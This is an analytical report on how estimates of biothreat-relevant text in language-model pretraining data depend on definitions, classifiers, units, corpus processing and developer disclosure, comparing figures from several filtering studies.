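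They also trained larger models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and calculated how much computing a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model. It would need about one thirtieth of the computing used to train the document-filtered model, and less than one seven-thousandth of that used to train the token-filtered model. The token figure is for a version of the method that replaced each medical token with a placeholder. For this test, they set each classifier's threshold to maximise its own F1, so the two filters removed different amounts of text.

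These results support token filtering in medicine but may not carry over to biothreats. Medical text is common on educational websites and has a distinctive vocabulary, while biothreat-relevant text is rare and its danger may depend on what a whole passage explains. The word "incubate" could appear in a dangerous protocol or a yoghurt recipe, so its label has to come from the surrounding text. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that an autoencoder may not have suitable features for harder subjects. They also tried giving every token the label of its sentence or document, and classifiers trained on these rough labels were only slightly worse. This suggests that a developer could train a token classifier from document labels such as those in the WMDP-Bio paper sets. Nobody appears to have published a token-level prevalence for biothreat-relevant text.

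### Which unit to use

A developer who wants to know how much training data a filter removes should count tokens, because training compute depends on the number of tokens. Removing 5% of documents might remove 3% or 11% of the training text, as in the annealing data. Some developers will want to make up the lost tokens. O'Brien and colleagues did this by going through the filtered data slightly more than once, so that their filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

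The number of documents is more useful for planning a review, as long as the documents are short. At an ordinary reading speed, a 77,000-token book takes about four hours, so an estimate of one minute per document would be far too low for a corpus with many books. A better method would be to count the flagged chunks and show reviewers only those, with enough surrounding text to understand them.

The unit should also determine how a researcher draws a sample. In the invented corpus at the start of this section, a random document has a one in 24 chance of being the book, even though the book contains 77% of the text. To estimate token prevalence, the researcher could pick random token positions and have experts read the text around each one to judge whether the token belongs to a relevant passage. Documents would then come up in proportion to their length. The formulas for sampling error still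 apply if the researcher picks each position independently, but an upper limit calculated from a sample with no relevant tokens would apply to the share of tokens that are relevant, not the share of documents.

None of these units directly measures what a model learns. Tokens are probably the closest, since a model learns by predicting them and short stretches of text can matter. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on English documents. Some of the documents contained a few words of French, and researchers were able to get basic French out of the model, even though a count of French documents would have been close to zero.

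But a token can be about a subject without teaching a model much about it. A list of disease names contains many medical tokens but very little medical knowledge. A token can also improve a model's abilities in a subject without being about it. For example, a general statistics lesson might help a model read drug trials. Rathi and Radford's classifier detects tokens related to medical knowledge, and they note that it could miss some influential tokens. Measuring influence directly would mean estimating how each piece of text changes the trained model, which is much harder than labelling.

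#### Repeated copies

Whatever the unit, researchers must also decide whether to count duplicates. Suppose a corpus of 100,000 documents has 100 relevant ones, and 50 of these are copies of the same page. Prevalence is 0.1% if every copy counts, but about 0.05% (51 of 99,951) if each distinct page counts once.

Removing a duplicated page from the training data means losing the tokens in every copy, but reviewers need to read the page only once if a program can apply their decision to the other copies. Repetition gives the model more chances to memorise a page, though the 50th copy is unlikely to teach it as much as a new page would. A researcher could report both the number of occurrences and the number of distinct texts, since removing duplicates from the corpus would reduce the first much more than the second.

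Different documents can contain the same passage. If 30 news sites each quote the same paragraph from a report, counting documents gives 30, while counting distinct passages gives one for the quoted paragraph.

#### Context that spans passages

Dividing documents into passages can also separate text from the context that makes it relevant. If a manual names a machine on page one and calls it "the unit" from then on, an expert who reads only page 40 may not be able to tell what the instructions are for. If a passage boundary falls in the middle of an explanation, a classifier may give both halves a low score. Overlapping passages reduce this risk, but the researcher must then avoid counting the shared text twice.

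The best chunk length depends on its purpose. O'Brien and colleagues trained their language models on sequences of 2,048 tokens, a quarter of their classifier's maximum input length. The classifier could therefore connect parts of a document that never appeared together in a training sequence. Longer chunks are useful for judging what a document is about, while chunks of 2,048 tokens would be closer to the sequences the models were trained on.

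With token filtering, a count of the tokens a model was trained to predict can leave out text that was in its input. Besides replacing medical tokens with a placeholder, Rathi and Radford tried leaving them in place without training the model to predict them. This keeps the surrounding sentences coherent, but the model still gets the medical words as context and may learn something from them.

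## How the corpus and its processing change the figure

Two groups could use the same definition, classifier and unit and still get different prevalence figures, because developers process web pages heavily before training on them. A step that removes documents changes prevalence if it removes relevant and irrelevant ones at different rates. When relevant documents are rare, the effect is roughly:

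prevalence after a step = prevalence before × (share of relevant documents kept / share of irrelevant documents kept)

If a filter keeps 60% of relevant documents and 30% of the others, a prevalence of 0.1% becomes about 0.2%. The ratios between these two rates multiply over successive filters, so a later filter that is half as likely to keep relevant documents as others would bring the prevalence back to about 0.1%. Nobody appears to have measured these ratios for biothreat-relevant text. Existing evidence covers broader groups, such as science, health or technical writing.

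Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, give document counts for most of the steps in building an English web corpus at the Chinese company Meituan:

| Stage | Documents left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled from 2013 to 2024 | 184.9 billion | |
| After removing exact copies | 41.4 billion | 22.4% |
| After removing spam and adult sites | 39.1 billion | 94.5% |
| After applying simple quality rules | 34.2 billion | 87.3% |
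| After scoring quality with a model | 23.2 billion | 68% |

Only about one in eight crawled documents reached this stage, and the team then removed near-copies and sampled from the rest. Most of the documents lost were repeats, and 56% of the distinct documents remained.

### Capture, text extraction and language

The hospital page about gene therapy can enter a corpus only if a crawler stores it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced eight web addresses and found that one blocked AI crawlers and another loaded its text only in a browser, so the archive stored an empty page. They also cite earlier work showing that over 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in the C4 web corpus fully blocked AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. The effect on technical biology's share of a corpus would depend on whether scientific publishers block crawlers more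 or less often than other sites, and there is no data on this.

Text extraction, the next step, separates a page's main text from its menus and advertisements. It mostly changes the content of documents rather than their number. Freeburg describes how C4 kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. On a recipe page, this would keep the instructions and delete the list of ingredients. A laboratory page could lose its headings, tables and lists of materials in the same way, leaving too few keywords for a screen to flag it. The laboratory example is an inference, since no one has published keyword counts for the same pages under different extractors.

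DCLM uses Resiliparse to extract text because it was eight times faster than FineWeb's extractor and gave equally good models. Resiliparse also keeps about 10% more text, including some section titles, so a keyword rule might flag slightly more documents in DCLM than in the same pages prepared for FineWeb.

A language filter then removes text that doesn't seem to be in the chosen language. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,904 unprocessed pages from 2026 crawls, and only 28.1% were in English, so an English-only corpus loses most of the crawl at this step. Because scientists publish mainly in English, the filter probably raises the share of technical biology, but this is also an inference without data.

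### Quality filtering

Developers usually start with simple rules, called heuristic filters, such as removing pages that are very short or have too many symbols. These filters can also remove technical writing. Li, Zhou and colleagues relaxed several of the rules to protect scientific text and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code. The traditional rules would have kept 32.6% of the documents, compared with 87.3% under the relaxed ones. That comparison covers pages on every subject, so it doesn't show how much of the difference was scientific text. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), heuristic filters would have removed between 80% and 88% of the tokens in each of the company's web collections on science and engineering, code, and mathematics.

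Zhang and colleagues ran reproductions of three well-known pipelines over unprocessed web pages and over 2,000 pages of technical documentation from open-source projects. Since all three pipelines keep only English, dividing the survival rate of the unprocessed pages by 28.1% gives a rough rate for English pages:

| Pipeline | All unprocessed pages kept | English pages kept (calculated) | Technical documentation kept |
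|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 8.7% | 31% | 0.3% |
| C4 | 15.3% | 54% | 55.3% |
| DCLM | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

C4's pipeline kept technical documentation about as often as other English pages, while FineWeb's was about 100 times less likely to keep it. The DCLM rates come from only about four surviving pages in each group, so the difference between them may be due to chance. Much of the loss came from a rule that most words on a page must contain a letter, which software documentation often breaks. A biology paper is mostly prose and would probably be kept much more often, although a page of measurements might not.

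Filters that use a trained model can have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues also tested text from Poison Fountain, a service that generates false but fluent technical documentation to spoil AI training data. DCLM's quality classifier scored 42.6% of this text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. The classifier seems to score technical writing highly, whether or not it is true. But DCLM's full pipeline kept only 0.1% of the Poison Fountain text, because other steps removed nearly all of it.

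FineWeb-Edu, which a classifier selected for educational value, is 19.01% science and 17.59% health by Li, Zhou and colleagues' topic labels. The two topics together made up 6.3% of the French web pages described earlier. Some of that gap may come from the different language and topic classifier, but it is large enough to suggest that selecting for educational value raises the share of both topics.

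In their own corpus, with the relaxed rules, the mix of topics stayed roughly stable through filtering and deduplication. So the effect of quality filtering on the share of technical biology depends on the filter. Strict rules probably reduce that share, educational classifiers probably increase it, and a corpus that has been through both could end up with a larger or smaller share than it started with.

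### Deduplication

Removing exact copies lowers prevalence if relevant documents have more copies than other documents, and raises it if they have fewer. Much of the repetition on the web is commercial or automatic. Li, Zhou and colleagues found nearly identical pages, such as salary calculators for different states, in groups as large as hundreds of thousands. Removing such pages raises the share of other text, including technical biology. But scientific abstracts also appear on many sites, and removing their copies lowers the share of technical biology. No one has measured which effect is larger.

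Newer deduplication methods compare meaning instead of wording, which could reduce the amount of technical biology in a corpus. Two different papers on the same virus share so much vocabulary that a program may treat them as copies. In the highest similarity band, 37.5% of the document pairs that a simple cut-off would have treated as duplicates were not duplicates. Li, Zhou and colleagues reduced this to 28.03% by requiring several matches before deleting a document. These rates cover all subjects. The team's concern that specialist documents are affected most is plausible, but this measurement did not test it.

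### How few captured pages reach a released corpus

Zhang and colleagues traced individual web pages into a public corpus, which is rarely done. They studied tarpits, which trap AI crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl had stored 36 pages from one maze in two crawls from 2025. The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb built from those crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one of the 36 pages.

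That is a survival rate of 2.8%, but with so few pages the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07% to 14.5%. All 36 pages came from one site and contained machine-generated nonsense, so a hospital page would probably be more likely to survive. The result fits the team's reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline, which kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages and 8.7% of unprocessed pages overall.

Survival rates this low make it hard to estimate prevalence in training data from pages found on the web. Someone who found 1,000 relevant pages in Common Crawl could expect about 90 of them to be in FineWeb at the general rate, or about three if they survived filtering at the same rate as software documentation.

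### Mixing and upsampling

After cleaning, developers decide how much of each kind of text to use. They often favour science on purpose, which can change prevalence a lot. When Li, Zhou and colleagues sampled their cleaned documents to favour well-written and informative ones, the share on science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose from 19.74% to 33.58%. If every relevant document were in that group and were sampled like the rest of it, prevalence would rise by 70%.

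A developer can also add extra copies of documents on one subject, which is called upsampling. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a medical filter that selects documents by topic, type, depth of reasoning and quality. It keeps 235 million of 23.6 billion web documents, or 1%. If a developer used each of those documents five times and everything else once, they would make up nearly 5% of what the model reads but still only 1% of the distinct documents.

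Freeburg reports that books have moved in the other direction, falling from about 15% of the Pile (2020) to 0.2% of the tokens in Dolma (2024). Some of the lost books were presumably biology textbooks, but the figures do not separate textbooks from novels.

#### The same tools on two mixtures

The clearest evidence that the corpus matters comes from the EleutherAI–AISI study, because O'Brien and colleagues ran the same blocklist and classifier over their web pretraining data and their annealing mixture. No other public study appears to have made this comparison for biothreat-relevant text. The last column below removes the web pages from the annealing mixture, assuming that the tools flagged them at the same rates as the web pages in the pretraining data:

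| | Web pretraining data | Annealing mixture | Annealing mixture without web pages (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 410 million | 89 million | 69 million |
| Flagged by the blocklist | 8.42% | 9.36% | 9.6% |
| Also flagged by the classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% | 2.3% |
| Share of blocklist hits that the classifier confirmed | 11% | 22% | 24% |

The annealing mixture has only about a tenth more relevant text than the web data when measured by keywords alone, but more than twice as much when measured by the classifier.

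The difference makes sense if most keyword hits are false positives. If the classifier is always right and the blocklist misses nothing, the blocklist wrongly flags about 7.5% of irrelevant documents in both collections. Doubling the share of relevant documents from about 1% to 2% then adds only one percentage point to the hit rate but doubles the blocklist's precision, from 11% to 22%. These false-positive rates may match partly by chance, because the annealing documents are more scientific, which should produce more false positives, but also shorter, which should produce fewer.

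Applying the blocklist's 11% precision on web pages to the annealing hits would give an estimate of 1.05% instead of 2.02%. The 22% precision behind the 2.02% estimate is too high if the classifier flags too many scientific papers.

This mixture is also richer in science than most. O'Brien and colleagues chose its contents partly to raise the unfiltered model's score on WMDP-Bio, so that the effect of filtering would be easier to see. But the mixture is small compared with the pretraining data, so combining the two gives a flag rate of 1.13%, not much above the 0.94% for web pages alone.

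Filtering can change the precision again. In the version of the mixture with 4.96% of documents removed, O'Brien and colleagues replaced those documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science similar. A keyword count would therefore give about 9.4% both before and after filtering, even though the filter had removed every document that the classifier scored above its threshold.

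### PDFs and other languages

Many developers now add text from PDF files, the usual format for scientific papers. In the French collections that Huang and colleagues studied, science was about three and a half times as common among PDFs as among web pages. But PDFs were 7% of the documents in the two collections combined, so adding all of them to the web pages would raise the share of documents about health or science only from 6.3% to 6.7%. PDFs would affect a count of tokens more, since they contain 32% of the words.

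The types of health document also differ between the web pages and the PDFs. Clinical guidelines rise from 3.3% of health documents among the web pages to 9.1% among the PDFs, while advertising falls from 14.5% to 3.1% and the share of biomedical science hardly changes. In this corpus at least, PDFs seem to add more text from hospitals and public agencies than from laboratories.

These numbers may not hold in other languages. *propella-1* (2026), which describes labels for over three billion documents, found that the same processing pipeline produces different quality distributions in different languages. A quality threshold that keeps most English papers might remove many papers in another language. Prevalence could then differ between the two languages in a corpus even if the original web pages were equally technical.

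### Crawl date

No measurements of biothreat-relevant text by crawl date seem to be public, so the effect of the pandemic has to be inferred. C4 comes from an April 2019 crawl, so it contains nothing about COVID-19. DCLM includes text written during the pandemic. The story about oil prices that O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed from it mentions the Omicron variant, which dates the story to late 2021 or later.

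A keyword screen that flags 7% of ordinary pages and 40% of pages about the pandemic would flag 7% of a corpus from 2019. It would flag 8.3% of a later corpus in which 4% of pages are about the pandemic, even if none of those pages were relevant.

True prevalence may have risen too. Researchers published a lot of technical virology during the pandemic, and much of it covers topics in WMDP-Bio. A higher flag rate on a newer corpus could come from this work, from news about lockdowns, or from both. To separate the two sources, a researcher could run the same screen over crawls from 2019 and 2021 and have experts label a sample of the flagged documents from each.

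The crawl date is only a rough guide to when people wrote the text. A crawl from 2024 contains pages from 2010 and 2020. A corpus that combines many years of crawls will have a smaller share of pandemic text than one built only from 2021 crawls.

### What to report about the corpus

A prevalence figure is comparable with others only if it comes with a description of the corpus that covers:

- its name and version, with the number of documents and tokens
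- the dates of the crawls
- the program that extracted the text
- the languages included and how the developer identified them
- the quality rules and classifiers, with their thresholds
- the method of removing duplicates, and whether it worked within each crawl or across all of them
- the share of each source, and how many times the model reads it
- the stage at which the researcher counted, including whether any safety filtering came first

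A breakdown by topic before and after quality filtering, like the one Wettig and colleagues made for their web corpus, would also help readers judge how much the filter changed the mix of topics.

O'Brien and colleagues give the name, size and language of their pretraining corpus and say they used a deduplicated copy. They also list every source in the annealing mixture. They don't give the crawl dates or name the extractor, so readers have to look those up in other work on DCLM. The blocklist and classifier together flagged 0.94% of 410 million documents in a deduplicated English web corpus, after quality filtering and before any filtering for biology. Even a description of the corpus this short makes the percentage much easier to interpret.

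## Why the published figures disagree

Published figures for the share of biothreat-relevant text run from 0.46% to 70.40%. Most of them measure what a filter flagged or removed, and the few that come closer to prevalence have to be calculated from other numbers:

| Source and date | Definition | Corpus and stage | Unit | Method and threshold | Percentage | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
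| O'Brien and colleagues, August 2025 | Biothreat proxy knowledge | DCLM web pages, pretraining | Documents | Blocklist, two or more terms | 8.42% | Flag rate, and removal rate of the strong filter |
| O'Brien and colleagues, August 2025 | Same | Annealing mixture | Documents | Same | 9.36% | Same |
| O'Brien and colleagues, August 2025 | Same | DCLM web pages, pretraining | Documents | Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | Removal rate |
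| O'Brien and colleagues, August 2025 | Same | Annealing mixture | Documents | Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 2.02% | Removal rate |
| O'Brien and colleagues, August 2025 | Same | Annealing mixture | Documents | Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | 4.96% | Removal rate |
| O'Brien and colleagues, August 2025 | Same, borderline text included | DCLM web pages, pretraining | Documents | Llama's labels on flagged pages | 0.96% (calculated) | Rough estimate of prevalence |
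| Chen and colleagues, August 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Anthropic's pretraining data | Documents | Classifier at 0.939 | Not given | None |
| *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, 2025 | A match with a keyword list | CORD-19 coronavirus research | Records | Compact, middle and comprehensive lists, any match | 0.46%, 20.87% and 70.40% | Removal rates |
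| Sharma and colleagues, 2026 | Terms from US policy and the Australia Group | bioRxiv papers, 2024–2025 | Papers | Any match in title or abstract | 4.5% | Flag rate |
| Sharma and colleagues, 2026 | At least one of 17 concerns | bioRxiv papers, 2024–2025 | Papers | GPT-4.1, average score of 3 or more | About 1% (calculated) | Rough estimate of prevalence |

The table leaves out the 20% of tokens removed in *DETER*, because that study filtered medical text and fixed the percentage in advance. It also leaves out the podcast estimate that controls would cover about 1% of biological data, because that estimate concerns datasets such as genetic sequences. Both rough estimates of prevalence depend on a language model's labels, and experts have not checked either set.

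Sources give different removal rates even for a single filter. The EleutherAI–AISI strong filter removes everything the blocklist flags. The paper gives 8.42% and 9.36% for the two stages of training, the Oxford press release gives 8–9%, and O'Brien and colleagues write in their blog post that the blocklist removes "~10% of training data". The blog post rounds up, since the filter removed about 8.6% of documents across both stages. The paper's 0.83% measures the computing spent on filtering, but it is easy to mistake for a removal rate because it is close to 0.94%.

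### The missing Anthropic figure

Chen and colleagues' 2025 post gives a threshold and the effects of filtering on test scores, but its text and captions don't give the share of documents or tokens removed. The captions describe charts of classifier accuracy and model performance. O'Brien and colleagues list Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 among company documents that mention filtering without saying precisely how much text the company filtered.

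The two 2025 filtering studies therefore cannot be compared on prevalence, and no published figures support a claim that one found several times as much biothreat-relevant text as the other. A figure in a newer Anthropic system card might not help much, because it would probably describe a different model, trained on different data with a different filter.

Someone might try to work out the missing share from the test results. The last column below shows how much each filter reduced a model's margin over random guessing on questions about hazardous knowledge:

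| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed | Reduction in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, classifier at 0.939 | Not given | Not given | 33% |
| EleutherAI–AISI, blocklist and classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% | 41% |
| EleutherAI–AISI, blocklist and classifier at 0.0105 | Not given | 4.96% | 62% |
| EleutherAI–AISI, blocklist only | 8.42% | 9.36% | 67% |

The size of a filter's effect is a poor guide to how much text it removed. In the last two rows, the share of annealing documents removed nearly doubles while the reduction hardly changes. An inaccurate filter could remove a tenth of a corpus and still leave most of the relevant documents in it. Anthropic's result is closest to that of the filter that removed about 1% of the pretraining documents, but Anthropic may have removed a different share. The two groups also trained different models and used different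 sets of questions.

Chen and colleagues could settle the matter by reporting how many documents their classifier scored and how many scored above 0.939. The size of the pool they filtered to build the dataset might also be enough. For example, if they started with 105 million documents, ended up with 100 million, and used every document that passed, the filter would have removed 5 million, or 4.8%.

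Either way, the result would cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. If the total were 3%, biology could account for 0.5% or 2.5%, so comparing it with the EleutherAI–AISI figures would also require a breakdown by subject.

### How far each choice moves the figure

The figures that do exist are enough to show how large gaps arise. In each row of this table, one thing changes and the rest stays the same:

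| What changes | From | To | Factor | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier reviews the blocklist's hits | 8.42% | 0.94% | 9.0 times lower | Web pages and blocklist |
| Annealing mixture replaces web pages | 0.94% | 2.02% | 2.1 times higher | Blocklist, classifier and threshold |
| Threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.0105 | 2.02% | 4.96% | 2.5 times higher | Documents, blocklist and classifier |
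| Comprehensive word list replaces compact one | 0.46% | 70.40% | 153 times higher | CORD-19 records |

The first three factors can be multiplied, because each row starts from the figure where the previous one ended:

8.42% / 9.0 × 2.1 × 2.5 = 4.9%

This matches the published 4.96% apart from rounding. The 8.42% for web pages and the 4.96% for the annealing mixture look fairly similar only because the richer mixture and the lower threshold offset most of the drop caused by the classifier.

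#### When multiplying fails

A reduction factor measured on one dataset may not apply to another. The classifier's review at a threshold of 0.5 lowers the figure by a factor of nine on the web pages, but by a factor of only 4.6 on the annealing mixture, from 9.36% to 2.02%.

One missing number shows how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model on data filtered with the classifier at 0.0105 in both stages, but they give the removal rate only for the annealing stage. The rate for the web pages could be estimated in two ways:

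- Lowering the threshold made the annealing figure 2.5 times higher. Applying that to the web pages gives 0.94% × 2.5, or about 2.3%.
- At the lower threshold, the classifier confirmed 53% of the blocklist's annealing hits. Applying that to the web pages gives 8.42% × 0.53, or about 4.5%.

Both calculations seem reasonable, but one result is almost twice the other. The true rate must be between 0.94% and 8.42%, because the lower threshold can't remove fewer documents than the higher one and the classifier processes only documents that the blocklist flags.

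The 153-fold factor applies even less well to other corpora. Multiplying the blocklist's 8.42% by 153 gives 1,288%, an impossible share. The factor is so large partly because CORD-19 is almost entirely about viruses. The same two lists might differ by much less on a web corpus, or by more if the compact list found almost nothing there.

#### When two factors overlap

Two choices overlap when they add or remove the same documents. A longer word list and a classifier's review are the clearest case, because the review removes many of the false positives that the longer list adds. Here is an invented corpus of one million documents, 1,000 of them relevant. Both lists catch every relevant document, and the classifier makes no mistakes:

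| | Flagged by the list | Left after review |
|---|---|---|
| Short list | 1% | 0.1% |
| Long list | 10% | 0.1% |

The counts from the lists differ tenfold before the review and are the same after it. Multiplying the list's tenfold effect by the review's hundredfold effect to explain a gap between two studies would therefore count the same 90,000 false positives twice. A real classifier makes mistakes, so some difference between the lists would remain after the review.

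Narrowing the definition and raising the threshold can also remove the same documents. Suppose a filter flags 4% of a corpus, and half of the flagged documents are news stories about the pandemic. Rewriting the definition to exclude those stories and retraining the classifier would cut the figure to 2%. Raising the threshold might also cut it to 2%, if the stories had the lowest scores. Doing both would leave 2% rather than 1%, because both changes remove the same stories.

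Changing the unit is simpler. For any set of flagged documents:

share of tokens = share of documents × (average length of flagged documents / average length of all documents)

This is exact, so the length ratio can be multiplied by any other factor. But the ratio has to be calculated from the final set of flagged documents. If a keyword rule favours long documents and a classifier then clears many of them, the ratio will be different before and after the classifier is applied.

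Because of these overlaps, there is no general way to divide a gap between two studies into percentages for definition, method, threshold and corpus. The percentages depend on the order in which the choices change. For example, the blocklist's figure for web pages is 8.42%, and switching to the annealing mixture and adding the classifier, in either order, brings it to 2.02%. Switching to the mixture raises the figure by 11% if it happens before the classifier is added, and by 115% if it happens after.

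### Whether the corpora simply contain different amounts

A simpler explanation for the disagreement is that some collections may contain more dangerous biology than others. This must be true to some extent, since under any sensible definition, dangerous biology is more prevalent in a collection of virology papers than in a collection of recipes.

The largest gaps, though, come entirely from differences in method. The 8.42% and 0.94% figures come from the same 410 million web pages, and the 0.46% and 70.40% figures come from the same coronavirus records.

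Comparing the two studies gives further evidence that a collection's contents are not the main influence on its score. Coronavirus research should score far above general web pages, and with the comprehensive list it does, at 70.40%. With the compact list it scores 0.46%, about 18 times lower than the EleutherAI–AISI blocklist's figure for the web, so the choice of list is enough to reverse the order of the two collections. The two calculated estimates of prevalence are also almost the same, although one is for a server full of biology papers and the other is for the web.

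The simpler explanation is strongest for the difference between 0.94% and 2.02%. Both figures come from the same tools and threshold, and the annealing mixture deliberately contains more science, so most of the gap could easily be real. But without labels for both sets, no one can tell how much of it comes from the classifier's mistakes on scientific papers.

To tell whether the published figures differ because of the corpora or the filters, researchers would have to run each group's filter on the other group's corpus. Suppose filter A flags 8% of corpus 1 and filter B flags 1% of corpus 2. If A also flags about 8% of corpus 2, and B about 1% of corpus 1, the difference comes from the filters. If both filters flag 8% of corpus 1 and 1% of corpus 2, it comes from the corpora. Real results would probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

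Flag rates alone could still mislead, because false positives can hide a real difference between corpora. This may be why the blocklist flagged similar shares of the web pages and the annealing mixture. A proper test would have the same experts label random samples from both corpora under the same criteria, including documents that neither filter flagged. If prevalence were equal, differences in method would explain the gap between the published figures.

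Anthropic could already do half of this test by running its classifier on the unfiltered pretraining and annealing data that O'Brien and colleagues have put online. Outsiders can't do the other half, because Anthropic has not released its pretraining data.

### What developers disclose about amounts removed

O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what companies had published by August 2025 and found documents from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others that mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content. None gave precise details of what the company had filtered, how, how much, or how it had judged the results.

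According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote in the model card for gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight models, that it had filtered the data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing an existing filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI also saw hints in OpenAI's publications that it had filtered the data for GPT-4o, an earlier proprietary model.

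From this, readers can learn the filter's subject and that it was not new, but not its removal rate. Even a published rate for GPT-4o would not establish the rate for gpt-oss, because the same filter can remove a different share of a different corpus. Like Anthropic's filter, this one also covers more than biology.

OpenAI's account of its safety tests on gpt-oss has a similar gap. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to compare their attempts to retrain a filtered model on hazardous material with OpenAI's. They note that OpenAI reported extensive attempts but not the number of examples, the batch size or the number of training steps.

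Some model cards describe pretraining data in very general terms. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) introduces the model as pretrained on a "general purpose data corpus", which could have had a lot of biology removed or none. The safeguards in the same introduction come after pretraining: training on examples of correct refusals, a fixed prompt that restates xAI's safety policy, and filters on what users type.

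O'Brien and colleagues found that no company had published an amount in the documents they reviewed, but that finding is over a year old, and companies have released many models since then. It is unclear whether any 2026 model card gives a removal rate. One good figure would add significantly to the table.

### The case for secrecy

Companies say little about their training data, which Biderman attributes to competition and worries about copyright. A removal rate broken down by source could help a competitor work out how much scientific text a company uses, or help a publisher show that the company had trained on its journals. A single percentage for the whole corpus would reveal much less.

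There is also a safety reason, which is strongest for the removed documents. In the conference version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data may become the main obstacle to retraining a filtered model to restore what it lacks. An attacker who can run 100 steps of training can probably run thousands more at little extra cost, but still needs suitable text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover only a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting high-quality data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require significant expert help, although they acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent on a dataset affects training results.

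A company that published the documents its filter had removed could save an attacker much of the work of finding them. Publishing the full criteria or the classifier might also help, since an attacker could use either to search other collections. The percentage of documents removed is far less useful. At most, a very low percentage might suggest that a model still has the knowledge, which an attacker could test more reliably by questioning the model.

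A company might also worry that people will misread the number. If its filter removed 9% of a corpus, journalists could report that 9% of its training data was about bioweapons, when most of the removed documents might be news stories and ordinary medical texts. The Oxford press release contains a milder version of this mistake. Publishing the figure with a plain description of the filter would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

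### The case for disclosure

Readers learn very little from a company's statement that it filters its data unless the company says how much it removed. The filter could have removed one document in 10,000 or one in ten. Biderman told Fortune, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

Researchers also need to know how much text is involved to compare safeguards fairly. *DETER* compares a method that suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining with RMU, which removes knowledge from a finished model, and gives both methods the same total number of medical tokens. Researchers could not make the same kind of comparison with a company's filter unless the company disclosed how much text the filter removed.

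*DETER* also follows Rathi and Radford in describing a filter's strictness by the share of tokens it removes, such as 20%, instead of by a score threshold, such as 0.939. This is more useful to outsiders, who can't interpret a threshold without the classifier that produced the scores.

Work on protein models shows that researchers can publish corpus sizes and still withhold dangerous material. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* gives the size of the corpus after each level of exclusion, and the rules and manual corrections that defined the levels. The researchers withheld the filtered data, the excluded data, the trained models and the retraining code. This was a cautious choice, since the paper's main finding, that retraining can undo the filtering at fairly low cost, could itself be hazardous. Criteria for filtering text are harder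 to publish than rules about which organisms to exclude, but the sizes of a text corpus before and after filtering are no more sensitive than those of a protein corpus.

The EleutherAI–AISI study similarly published percentages but withheld the filtered pretraining dataset. Outsiders rely on those percentages for almost everything they can work out about the disagreement, and there is no sign that the figures have helped anyone do harm. Safety is a convincing reason to withhold documents and detailed criteria, but a weak reason to withhold a total.

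The commercial argument is harder to dismiss, because a company may not want to reveal anything about its own corpus. It could instead run its filter on a public one, such as the copy of DCLM that O'Brien and colleagues used, and publish the share of documents flagged, which would reveal nothing about its training data. If the filter flagged 3% of those 410 million web pages, readers could compare that with the 8.42% and the 0.94%, knowing that the corpus did not cause the difference.
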